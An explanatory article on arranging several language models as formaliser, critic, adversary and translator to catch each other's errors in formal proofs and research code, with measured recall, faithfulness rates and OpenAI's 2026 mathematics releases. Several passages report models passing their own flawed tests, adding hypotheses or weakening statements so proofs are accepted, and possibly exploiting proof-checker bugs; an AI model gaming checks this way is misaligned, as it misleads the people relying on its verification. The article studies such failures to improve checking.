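# Using several language models in separate roles to catch each other's errors

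## The four roles and the errors each is meant to catch

A large language model is a program that has learnt from very large amounts of text to write prose, mathematics and computer code. Its mistakes tend to read as fluently as its correct work, and many people who use these models now have other models check the output. One way to organise the checking is to give four models separate roles. The first turns an informal claim into a formal statement, a proof or a program. The second reviews the result against a written checklist. The third tries to refute a version of the claim written without its symbols, and the fourth rebuilds the result in a second programming or proof language.

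A *role* is a job with its own instructions and its own view of the work. The models in the four roles are the *formaliser*, the *critic*, the *adversary* and the *translator*. They examine an *artefact*, which can be a claim, a proof, a program or a document. The set of four is a composite, as existing systems use some of these roles and add others. Most accounts of these systems are preprints from 2026, and some cover a single project.

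Separate roles do not require different models. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes a system that checks the proofs in statistics papers using eight roles, all filled by two Anthropic models. Models from one developer that share a lineage of data and training form a *model family*. In *How a Non-Theorist and Two AIs Proved a Theorem*, Weinhold (2026) instead used a model from a different developer for each of three jobs.

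Roles often also differ in what they have seen. A *fresh session* is a new conversation that contains nothing from the one that produced the artefact. *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems, gives its verifying model the problem and the finished proof, but not the prover's reasoning or failed attempts. In the project behind *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), a solver well into a long conversation tended to stick with its current approach, while the critic, which started each time in a fresh session, was much more likely to recommend a change of direction.

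To measure a check, researchers insert known faults, or *planted errors*, and compare them with what the check reports. *Recall* is the share of real errors that it finds, and *precision* is the share of reported errors that are real. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a preprint on review in fresh sessions, used artefacts with five planted errors each. The reviewing model reported an average of 4.5 problems per artefact, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Its recall was 27.1% and its precision was 31.5%. This method counts real flaws that nobody planted as false reports, so the true precision may be somewhat higher.

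### Why a model may repeat its own mistake

The cheapest check is to ask the model that made the artefact whether the artefact is right. But whatever produced the mistake is usually still there when the model looks again. Qin and Xu (2026), in *StatsClaw*, describe how this happens in statistical software: a model that misunderstands a formula writes code for the wrong formula, then writes tests that expect the wrong results, and the code passes. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, put a number on it. They examined 249 runs in which a model wrote engineering simulation code, checked it, submitted it and failed an independent evaluation. In 28.5% of these runs the model's own tests shared an error with its code. Tests that covered too little were far more common, at 73.1%, so the shared mistake is one failure among several. (Language models did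 the sorting, with categories that the researchers had worked out by hand.)

A fresh session alone does not fix this. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, using a fresh session each time and hiding where the answer came from. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. When a model solved the question again without seeing its earlier answer, it made the same error, or a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. It is unclear how far this applies to large models and written proofs, but *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a related failure in text. Models left errors in their own output uncorrected, but corrected the same errors when they came from outside.

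A check by the same model can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, gives reasons why a model can catch what it missed while writing. When checking, the model can focus on one claim instead of the whole task, compare several attempts that disagree, look up a source that the attempts left out, or follow a list of checks that people wrote after earlier failures. A well-designed role provides some of these advantages whichever model fills it.

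### What each model receives and returns

| Role | Receives | Returns | Errors it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formaliser | The informal claim and its source | A formal statement with a proof, or a program | Missing cases, steps that do not follow |
| Critic | The claim, the formal version and a checklist | A list of findings, each with its place and a reason | Differences between the claim and its formal version, unstated assumptions |
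| Adversary | The claim with its symbols removed | A counterexample or an objection | Assumptions that the notation makes easy to overlook |
| Translator | The specification, without the existing program | A second program or proof, and its results | Coding slips, hidden behaviour of one language or package |

The formaliser's work is valuable mostly because a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, can check every step of a formal proof. A language model can write a persuasive argument with a gap in it, but the proof assistant will reject a formal proof with that gap. However, it certifies only the formal statement, and She and Wang point out that a Lean proof can be correct for a statement that differs from the one in print. The proof assistant cannot check *faithfulness*, which is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal claim.

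Faithfulness is therefore the critic's first concern. In KAPPA a reviewing model compares each formal statement with the paper before anyone tries to prove it, and goes through the hypotheses, the quantifiers, the domains and the constants. She and Wang built a trap for this step into one of their test papers, which asserts that a single constant bounds a quantity for every sample size. A formal version that lets the constant change with the sample size would be easy to prove and would miss the point of the claim. (The drafting model avoided the trap, so the reviewer had nothing to reject on that occasion.)

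The adversary works with the symbols removed, either by replacing suggestive names with meaningless ones or by having the claim retold in plain words without formulas. Parts of this role exist in practice. In *New open tool*, fernanda explains that the program claimcheck has a model translate a formal lemma back into English without seeing the original requirement, then compares the translation with that requirement. In Weinhold's project, one model wrote proofs in mathematical economics, another checked them and retold them in economic language, and a third entered later as a hostile referee. Neither example fills the whole role, since claimcheck compares without attacking and Weinhold's referee attacked the finished proof, not a retelling of it. No human mathematician had reviewed Weinhold's proofs when she described them.

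Reviewers told to attack a document can make it worse. In *TriAdReview*, Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026) had two models review technical documents written by a third. One challenged the design decisions, and the other looked for ways the design could fail. The average score rose from 23.8 to 26.2 out of 50, but the score on requirements analysis, where a good document has to be complete, fell by 7.5% because the reviewers pressed for the removal of parts the task needed. The average gain is uncertain, because the model that gave these scores had also written the documents, and a second scoring model, which was one of the reviewers, found a smaller gain that was not statistically significant.

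The translator writes a new program from the same specification, and any difference in the results must be explained. *Claude Code Skills for Academic Research*, a set of instructions for auditing research code, includes this step on the premise that if a model's Python code has a subtle bug, its R code will probably have a different one. The instructions do not test this assumption. A second language can also expose faults that no reading of the code would reveal. In *He fit the same statistical models with three different software* (2026), the economist Scott Cunningham reports running 96 identical specifications of a common estimator in R, Python and Stata, using two packages in each. Some estimates differed by a factor of five. He traced the differences to how each package behaves when an intermediate calculation breaks down. Some stop, some carry the invalid result forward, and some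 fit a simpler model without warning.

### An invented example

In a made-up example small enough to check by hand, someone claims that a majority vote of three checkers, each right more than half the time, is right more often than one checker alone.

The formaliser writes *p* for the probability that a checker is right, and treats the three as independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Together that makes 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or 0.896 at *p* = 0.8. The formal statement then reads: for every *p* greater than 1/2 and at most 1, 3*p*² − 2*p*³ is strictly greater than *p*. The proof assistant rejects the proof, and a factorisation shows why:

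3*p*² − 2*p*³ − *p* = *p*(2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 1 the last factor is zero, so three checkers who never err are no more accurate than one such checker, and the strict inequality fails at that single point.

Excluding *p* = 1 or writing "at least as well" would easily fix the claim, but the person who made it should choose between them. KAPPA found almost the same problem in a test paper, which stated that the variance of a sample proportion, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, is positive for *p* in "the unit interval". This is true if the interval excludes its endpoints, but false at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 if it includes them. KAPPA proved the first reading, refuted the second, and recorded an ambiguity for the authors to resolve.

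Now the critic takes the corrected statement and goes down its checklist. One line on the list requires a source in the original wording for every assumption in the formal version. The original says that each checker is right more than half the time. The formal version uses one letter for all three, so it has assumed that they are equally accurate, and nothing in the original says so. The proof assistant could not object, because the statement with a single *p* is true. If the accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right with probability

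(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.792.

This is well below the best checker's 0.9 but above the 0.7 expected from a checker picked at random, so "one alone" was also ambiguous.

The adversary receives a story without the symbol *p*. In the story, three inspectors look at the same machine part, each is right more often than wrong, and the verdict of any two stands. The adversary is told to find a way for the panel to be no better than one inspector, and it suggests that the three may have learnt from the same source. If they did, and always err together, the second and third votes add nothing, so a panel of inspectors who are each right with probability 0.8 is also right with probability 0.8. The formula assumes independence when it multiplies the probabilities, but no symbol marks that assumption for a reader to question. It is easier to notice in a story about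 three people who learnt from one textbook. The same kind of fault occurs in real proofs. Weinhold's hostile referee found that one of her proofs relied on a conditional independence that earlier moves in the model had already destroyed.

The formaliser had also written a short script that lists the eight possible combinations of right and wrong answers and adds up the probabilities of those in which the vote succeeds. For *p* = 0.8, it printed 0.992. The translator receives only the written specification, writes its own script in another language, and gets 0.896. The disagreement does not show which script is wrong, but it gives someone a reason to check. The error is in one comparison in the formaliser's script, which counted every combination with at least one right answer as a majority, giving 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. If the translator had worked from that script line by line, it would probably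 have copied the error.

It would also have missed the slip if the specification had defined a majority wrongly, since both scripts would then have printed 0.992. Qin and Xu face this problem in StatsClaw, where one model reads the source material and writes separate instructions for the models that build, simulate and test. None of those three sees the others' instructions, but a misreading by the planning model reaches all of them. They have the planning model write out its understanding of the material first, so that a person can inspect it before any code exists.

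After the four passes, the claim is now narrower and correct. If three checkers are equally accurate, make errors independently, and are each right more than half the time but not always, their majority vote is right more often than any one of them alone.

### Finding errors and missing different ones

The example gives each role exactly one error to catch, which is tidier than real work. A decent checklist includes a line about independence, and anyone who puts *p* = 0.8 into the formaliser's formula will notice that its script is wrong. Several roles may find the same errors and miss the same others. Whether each check finds errors and whether the checks miss different ones therefore need to be assessed separately. Two checks that each find 60% of the errors will together find 60% if they catch the same ones, and 84% if their misses are independent.

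Models may fail on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent, and their *error correlation* is the degree to which this happens. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that all the models in an arrangement tend to miss. Adding another role with the same blind spot makes the process longer and the result look safer without catching more of those errors.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a preprint, tested reviewers on 30 artefacts with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the model that had written the artefacts and a strong model from another developer did not differ significantly on a score combining recall and precision. Of the planted errors that at least one of the two found, both found only 41.2%. But separate sessions of the same model also overlapped by only 52.2%, compared with 37 to 46% for different models. Song presents these overlaps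 as a description, not a test of error correlation. On these figures, running the first model again might provide a good part of what a second model seems to add.

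## The formaliser: putting a claim into a form a machine can check

The formaliser's whole job is *autoformalisation*, the translation of informal mathematics into a formal language by a program. The model chooses definitions for the terms in the claim, uses them to state the claim, writes a proof, and repairs the proof using the checker's messages. The checker catches nearly all mistakes in the proof, so most of the difficulty is in getting the definitions and the statement right.

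### From an informal claim to a checked proof

The corrected claim about majority voting looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem vote (p : ℝ) (h₁ : 1/2 < p) (h₂ : p < 1) :
    p < 3*p^2 - 2*p^3
```

The brackets declare a real number *p* and two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, and the second line gives the conclusion. Checkers and votes do not appear here, and the formaliser worked out 3*p*² − 2*p*³ by hand. A fuller version would define three independent events of probability *p* and prove that at least two of them occur with the probability given by the formula. The formaliser has to decide how much to define, and the machine does not check whatever it leaves out.

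Earlier models usually failed to formalise definitions. In *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs*, Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2025) had GPT-4o translate definitions from Wikipedia and from machine-learning papers into Isabelle. Isabelle accepted 11% of the Wikipedia definitions and 13% of those from papers, compared with 25% for a standard set of school and competition problems. In at least half of the definitions, the model used names that Isabelle could not find. Newer models translate whole textbooks, though they still have trouble with topics missing from the formal library.

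The model usually starts with a skeleton, in which it states the theorem in full and writes `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean compiles this with a warning, which shows that the statement is at least well formed, and the model then replaces each `sorry` with a proof. When an attempt fails, Lean returns an error and a description of what remains to prove. Telling a model only whether its text is correct is much less useful. When Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, the number of definitions that passed rose by one in each of their two sets. A small model trained for mathematics did worse after the same message.

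The system in *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) checks a proof attempt in 0.03 to 0.05 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 2.6 seconds for compiling the whole file, so a model can make many attempts quickly. It also records failed attempts outside the conversation, because models in long runs lose track of them and try the same broken proof again.

If the formal version is a program, running it replaces the proof, and the result covers only the inputs tested.

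### What a proof assistant guarantees

The core of a proof assistant is a small program, the *kernel*, that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. When the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses, given the definitions and axioms in the file. A leftover `sorry` or an extra axiom undermines this guarantee, but both are easy to list, and LeanFlow checks for them at the end. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement faithfully expresses the original claim.

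Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, explain what a human check adds. One instance of GPT-5 writes a proof in prose, and another looks for faults until it accepts the proof. The first instance then writes a Lean version, a person compares the hypotheses and conclusion of the two versions, and Lean checks the formal proof. If neither the person nor Lean makes a mistake, the Lean proof is a valid proof of the theorem. The prose proof may still be wrong, because nobody has compared its steps with those of the Lean proof. Le Duc and Liberti also warned that formalisation was taking much longer than they expected, and that readers should not yet treat any of their proofs as correct.

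This division of labour is attractive because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Miranda (2026) points out in *Asking the Right Question* that few people can follow the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but many can check that a Lean statement expresses the theorem. This is a favourable example because the theorem needs only whole numbers and powers, which Lean already defines. In a newer field, the reader must also check each new definition in the statement and every definition it depends on.

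The kernel is also software, and bugs in Lean's kernel have let it accept false statements. One bug let through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, although people who read the proof could see that it was fake. Specialists in formal verification disagree about how serious this problem will become. Some expect that a model trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts will find a flaw subtle enough to occupy experts for days. Others think that tools for inspecting suspicious proofs, and several independently written kernels, would expose it. For now, formal statements that don't match the original claim are a much more common problem.

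### How a formal statement can miss the claim

Four small variations on the voting example show how this happens. Lean would accept a proof in each case.

**Contradictory hypotheses.** Suppose the formaliser declares *p* as a natural number (ℕ) instead of a real number (ℝ), and rewrites the first hypothesis to avoid the fraction:

```
theorem vote_nat (p : ℕ) (h₁ : 1 < 2*p) (h₂ : p < 1) :
    p < 3*p^2 - 2*p^3
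```

The first hypothesis requires *p* to be at least 1 and the second requires it to be less than 1. No natural number satisfies both, so the theorem doesn't apply to any value of *p*. Because anything follows from a contradiction, Lean would also accept a proof of the opposite conclusion. A good test is to ask for one value that satisfies all the hypotheses.

**A quantifier in the wrong place.** Someone claims that a single panel size gives more than 99% accuracy for every *p* above 1/2. Let `acc n p` be the accuracy of a panel of 2*n* + 1 independent checkers. The first line below is the claim and the second is what the formaliser writes:

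```
∃ n, ∀ p, 1/2 < p → p ≤ 1 → 0.99 < acc n p
∀ p, 1/2 < p → p ≤ 1 → ∃ n, 0.99 < acc n p
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In the formaliser's version, the panel can grow as *p* gets closer to 1/2, and this version is true. The claim itself is false, because the accuracy of any fixed panel falls towards 1/2 as *p* does.

**A definition that differs from the informal notion.** Here *k* is the number of right answers in a panel of *n*:

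```
def majority (n k : ℕ) : Prop := n ≤ 2*k
```

This definition counts a tie as a majority. Three checkers cannot tie, so a test with three would not reveal the problem. For two checkers at *p* = 0.8, the panel succeeds with probability 0.96 under this definition, but a real majority needs both to be right, which has probability 0.64. Lean's conventions can cause similar trouble. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and division by zero gives zero.

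**A missing case.** The claim is now that, for *p* strictly between 0 and 1, the panel beats a single checker exactly when *p* is above 1/2. The full conclusion would be:

```
p < 3*p^2 - 2*p^3 ↔ 1/2 < p
```

The double arrow means "if and only if". If the formaliser submits the original theorem `vote`, it has proved that the panel wins above 1/2 but not that the panel does not win at or below 1/2.

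### Error rates in whole textbooks

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, measured how often statements that compile fail to match their source text. They had coding agents translate a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Lean's main library, mathlib, hardly covers. Their project, OpenMath, produced complete proofs for 84 of the book's 175 statements. They also audited the published output of two other systems: RepoProver, which had translated a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, and M2F, which had translated hundreds of pages of analysis.

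A judging model checked whether each Lean statement implied the text and whether the text implied the Lean statement. A Lean statement that did not imply the text counted as divergent, but one stronger than the text was acceptable. In a separate check, one model translated the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and a model from another family compared that translation with the text.

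| Project | Statements judged directly | Divergent: Lean against the text | Divergent: back-translation against the text | Agreement between the checks | Agreement if the verdicts were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 95 | 42% | 40% | 73% | 52% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% | 26% | 75% | 62% |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 18% | 19% | 78% | 70% |

The last column is calculated from the divergence rates. The two checks give almost the same rate for each project, which Meek and colleagues take as a sign that the rates don't depend on one judge. But the checks agree much less about which statements are wrong. For RepoProver, their agreement is only eight points higher than unrelated verdicts would produce. The checks are therefore more useful for estimating a project's divergence rate than for identifying which statements to repair. The M2F figure is also weaker than it looks, because for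 1,834 of the 1,864 statements the "text" was M2F's own description of its Lean code.

Two of the researchers graded 20 OpenMath statements and agreed with all ten of the judging model's "acceptable" verdicts and eight of its ten "divergent" verdicts. In the other two cases, the model had misread a common Lean convention in which a constant appears as a parameter. If two in ten of its "divergent" verdicts are wrong throughout the project, OpenMath's true rate of divergence is about a third rather than 42%. Twenty statements are too few to be sure, but either rate is high for files that compile.

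The most common fault in the sample was a missing part. One definition in the textbook introduces three quantities, but the Lean version includes only one of them. One theorem concerns matrices of any size *n* × *n*, but the agents proved it only for *n* = 1 to *n* = 7, as seven separate theorems. In other cases, the agents added hypotheses. To one theorem they added a bound on the size of a matrix, labelled "norm obligation", which suggests they assumed something they should have proved.

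Meek and colleagues think library coverage explains much of the gap between OpenMath and RepoProver. This is plausible, since an agent that has to build the definitions has more chances to get them wrong. However, the books, models and systems also differed.

### Translating the formal text back into words

Back-translation turns a question about code into a comparison of two pieces of English, which many more people can judge. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a program make the comparison, using logic instead of English. A model translates a rule from the Texas traffic or wildlife code into logic, a fresh call translates the logic back into English, and another translates that English into logic again. A *solver*, a program that searches for a situation in which two formulas give different answers, then compares the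 two logical versions, so nobody has to supply a correct translation.

Before any repair, the two versions matched for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the legal code. When they did not match, a model diagnosed which translation had gone wrong, and the system redid that translation and the steps after it. After up to three rounds of repair, 78% to 86% of the rules matched.

To see whether a match meant the logic was faithful, the researchers had a small language model compare each rule's original wording with its back-translation. The model judged the two unrelated or contradictory for 9% to 24% of the rules that matched and 14% to 46% of those that did not. A match is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, although the small model makes mistakes on legal text too.

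A match proves so little because the later steps can preserve a mistake made in the first translation. If a rule tells drivers to slow down and sound the horn, and the first translation into logic drops the horn, the back-translation will mention only slowing down. A perfect second formalisation will then match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that such an omission passes their check. Comparing the back-translation with the original rule would reveal it.

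Comparing the English can also fail if one model translates in both directions, even in fresh sessions. A model that writes "majority" as "at least half" may well turn "at least half" back into "majority". The two mistakes cancel, so the English texts agree. If the model then formalises the word a second time, it will probably write "at least half" again, and the logical versions will agree too. Suggestive names make this more likely, because the model can copy the name `majority` without working out what the definition contains. Amrollahi and colleagues noticed that their back-translations tended to repeat the names in the logical vocabulary word for word.

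A different model may not have the same confusion. In OpenMath, Claude wrote the Lean code, a DeepSeek model translated it back and an OpenAI model compared the English versions. Nobody has measured what this mixture added, but Amrollahi and colleagues swapped models for the diagnosis step. GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, regardless of where it occurred. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 in this step alone raised the number of matching rules from 124 to 136 out of 150 for traffic, and from 60 to 72 out of 77 for wildlife.

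Much of the trouble came from GPT-5.2's instructions, which were to examine the translations in order and stop at the first fault. Without that rule, it located the fault in the first translation in only 9% and 16% of its diagnoses. The researchers did not repeat the repairs with the new instructions, so a better prompt might have achieved much the same gain without adding Claude as a second model.

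The solver needed less than a second for each comparison because the rules use fairly simple logic. Lean statements are harder to compare because someone has to prove each statement from the other, and failing to find a proof does not show that they differ.

### Approving the statement before the proof

If a model cannot prove a theorem, it can add a hypothesis or weaken the conclusion, and Lean will accept a proof of the easier version. LeanFlow therefore settles the statements before the proving starts. It links every declaration to the passage it comes from and drafts the statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Reviewing models in fresh sessions compare each statement with its source and either approve it or send it back for redrafting. LeanFlow then locks the approved statements, so the proving model can add intermediate results but cannot change what it has to prove. This order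 also saves work, because a proof is lost if its statement fails review afterwards.

The published experiments do not show how much this *statement gate* helps. Milikić and colleagues removed other parts of LeanFlow in turn, but every version began with the same reviewed statements. The closest figure comes from a benchmark of research mathematics with reference translations, where an automatic test found 75.7% of LeanFlow's statements equivalent to the reference, compared with 72.9% when the model had only a command line. This small difference reflects everything LeanFlow adds, not just the gate. Some of the statements that failed the test may still be faithful, because the test can miss an equivalence.

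A reviewer also has to tell the formaliser what to fix. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, replace the single verdict with eight separate checks. The proof assistant performs five of them, on matters such as grammar and types. For the other three, a model compares the formal text with the source:

- Does every symbol refer to something in the source or its context?
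- Does every formal statement correspond to a claim in the source?
- Does every key claim in the source appear in the formal text?

The last question is about dropped cases. The system repairs whatever scores worst, then checks again. On ProofNet, a benchmark of formal mathematics, separate checks raised the pass rate by about 8% over a single overall judgement.

Xu and colleagues also analyse how far such a loop can go. Let *g* be the remaining distance from a perfect formalisation, and let *η* be the judge's error rate. They assume that each round removes a fraction *λ* of the distance on average, while the judge's errors put back up to *bη*, where *b* is a constant:

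*g*(next round) ≤ (1 − *λ*) × *g* + *bη*

The distance then settles at or below *bη*/*λ*. A more accurate judge lowers this limit, but extra rounds do not. Taking a majority vote over *T* independent calls to the judge cuts the error rate to at most exp(−2*T*(1/2 − *η*)²). If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, a vote over 25 calls is wrong at most about 1% of the time.

Like the voting formula in the earlier example, this bound assumes the errors are independent. But a judge that misreads a definition will probably misread it in most of the 25 calls, and the vote will then be wrong too.

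### Machine-written mathematics in bulk

People who set problems for models need faithful formal statements before any proof exists, because a model could "solve" a misstated problem without making progress on the real one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a benchmark of 68 open problems in which Lean checks the answers. Another project had already formalised 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI had a model formalise the other 18. Epoch AI warns that these may contain errors, although they have passed its initial review.

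For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the help of a model, which then wrote a Lean proof of each argument. OpenAI released a much larger set on 6 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from a test of about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

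The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. If a statement or hypothesis changes, any Lean proof of the old version needs to be checked again. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the majority that have no Lean proofs.

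A Lean proof can be valid without showing anything about the prose it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the two do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Le Duc and Liberti had described this kind of mismatch a year earlier.

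A different dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, but it left the 1,147-page text with a committee of five physicists, who did not publish it at first. The committee later released the Lean code with an assessment. A critic objects in the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. The objection concerns what the theorem means, so it would stand even if every step of the Lean proof were correct. After the committee also released the full text, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, on the same blog, described the committee's assessments of the core result as mainly checking that the Lean code matches the claims in words.

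## The critic: reviewing the work against a checklist

If someone asks a critic only whether a formalisation is correct, the answer does not show which parts the critic examined. A checklist splits that question into narrow yes-or-no questions. The critic answers every one and quotes the passage that led to each "no".

### How a checklist review runs

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to write checklist items for judging texts such as summaries. People choose the qualities that matter, divide each into parts and write a question for each part. A model then adds variants and more specific questions, and filters out duplicates, questions about a different quality, and questions where "yes" would not mean a better text. Lee and colleagues left the first stage to people because models tended to confuse one quality with another.

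*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends that each item cover one thing and be objective enough to verify. Where possible, a program should check the item, since language models are poor at tasks such as counting letters.

Here is an invented checklist for a claim formalised in Lean. "Yes" always means a pass.

| | Question | What a "no" must quote or give |
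|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does every hypothesis in the formal statement have a source in the claim? | The hypothesis and the nearest words in the claim |
| 2 | Does the proof use every hypothesis? | The unused hypothesis |
| 3 | Can all the hypotheses hold at once? | The hypotheses that conflict |
| 4 | Does each definition match the meaning in the claim? | The definition and a case where the two differ |
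| 5 | Are "for every" and "there is" in the same order as in the claim? | Both passages |
| 6 | Does the statement treat boundary cases as the claim does? | The case, such as *p* = 1 |
| 7 | Does every part of the claim appear in the formal statement? | The missing words |
| 8 | Do units and number types match? | The quantity and its two readings |
| 9 | Does every cited result exist and support its use here? | The citation and what the source states |
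| 10 | Is the file free of `sorry` and extra axioms? | The line |

A program can answer item 10 and often item 2. For item 3, the critic can propose a value and Lean can confirm that it satisfies the hypotheses.

If the critic compares the theorem `vote` with the original claim about three checkers, the theorem fails item 1 of the checklist. The critic quotes `h₂ : p < 1` from the theorem and "each right more than half the time" from the claim, and notes that the claim sets no upper limit.

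A program can search for the words the critic quotes and discard any finding whose quotation isn't in the text. A real quotation gives a person a place to start checking the objection, though the objection may still be wrong. When the formal version leaves out part of the claim, the critic has to quote that part from the claim itself.

The last step is to combine the answers. Lee and colleagues use the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. This makes sense for measuring the quality of a summary, but a formalisation that passed nine of ten items and failed the other because it reversed the quantifiers would still score 0.9. For a formalised claim, one confirmed "no" should be enough to send it back.

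A program, rather than a model, should probably apply that rule. *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims in research papers, compared a program with a model that received the complete decision rules and the same claims and evidence. The model wrongly marked more claims as supported and found fewer of the known issues.

### What narrow questions catch and miss

A single verdict leaves more room for a general impression than a checklist does, and models often lean towards accepting the work. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judging models, the three best judges made 60 to 65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer. That share depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong.

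An overall score can hide large differences in quality. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* compares two responses to a request for a Spanish translation, one perfect and the other a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. A judging model gave both 100 out of 100 overall, but when it scored them against a two-item checklist, they received 95.2 and 0. The program that accompanied the checklist also gave both 100, so a check by code can be too narrow to catch such differences.

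The main weakness of a checklist is that it may miss an error that no item names. The invented list above has no item about independence, and `vote` does not state independence as a hypothesis that the critic could question under item 1, so a critic could answer all ten items correctly and never mention it.

An overall detection rate can hide such a gap. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults, but it passed all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A rule-based checker caught 71%, a majority vote of judging models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

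Missing checklist items were also a common problem in *InterA11y* (2026), a study of checkers that look for barriers to disabled users on websites. The model-based checkers found only about 30 to 50% of the errors. Most misses happened because the instructions lacked the relevant criterion or the model had too little evidence, such as how a page behaves in use. To check a formalised claim, the critic needs the source and every definition the statement depends on, as well as the checklist.

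Adding items to the checklist also has drawbacks. If each item has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, a correct artefact will trigger at least one in about 40% of reviews with ten items and 72% with 25. When *FactReview* added checks on secondary claims within the same time and token budget, the share of known issues the system found rose by 1.3 percentage points, but its coverage fell by 1.5 points. Choosing checks to fit each paper's claims worked better than using the same list for every paper.

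Studying failures can reveal missing checklist items. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, one model wrote a list after seeing responses of varying quality and describing how they could fail. The researchers graded 50 of these lists and found them more comprehensive than lists written from the instruction alone, at 82% against 74%. GPT-4o's grades for 500 lists showed the reverse, at 65% against 69%. However, a model trained with the failure-based lists did better on two of three benchmarks and about equally well on the third. For formalisation, the faults found in textbook projects such as OpenMath would be a good source of items.

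### Experiments with and without a checklist

Lee and colleagues tested 12 models on summaries and dialogues. They compared their checklists with G-Eval, a method in which a model rates each quality on a numerical scale. For summaries, agreement between the models rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 with the checklists, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The models' scores moved towards human ratings much less consistently. GPT-4o's correlation with them rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo's only rose from 0.51 to 0.52. For dialogues, the correlation for one smaller model, Mistral-Small, fell from 0.58 to 0.47. Greater agreement between models is useful if people want scores that do not depend on the choice of model, but it is weak evidence that the models catch more errors, because models that miss the same errors would also agree.

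Another test gave mixed results. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues generated checklists in six ways and gave them to eight models. One way used the prompt from TICK, an earlier method in which a model writes a checklist for each instruction. When the models chose the better of two responses, six of the eight did worst without a checklist, and three did best with checklists from TICK's prompt.

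When scoring single responses, each model did better with some checklists than with none, and worse with others. No method of writing the checklists was consistently best. Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only where a model's repeated verdicts disagreed. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and method when the models chose between responses, but in none when they scored single responses.

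*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* gives the cleanest comparison, because the same large model judged responses with and without a checklist, using nearly identical prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of a smaller model on the two sets of judgements, then tested how well the copies followed instructions.

| Benchmark | Before training | Single overall score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
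| InFoBench, requirements met | 78.1% | 76.1% | 84.1% |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |

The checklist version also used programs for some items. Without them it still reached 73.8% on FollowBench, so the programs do not account for the whole advantage.

None of these three experiments counted the errors found in a proof. The closest evidence is the modest gain that Xu and colleagues found from separate checks on ProofNet. A free-form review may also find errors that nobody thought to put on the checklist, so it would be sensible to run the checklist and then ask the critic what else, if anything, looks wrong.

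### CriticGPT and invented bugs

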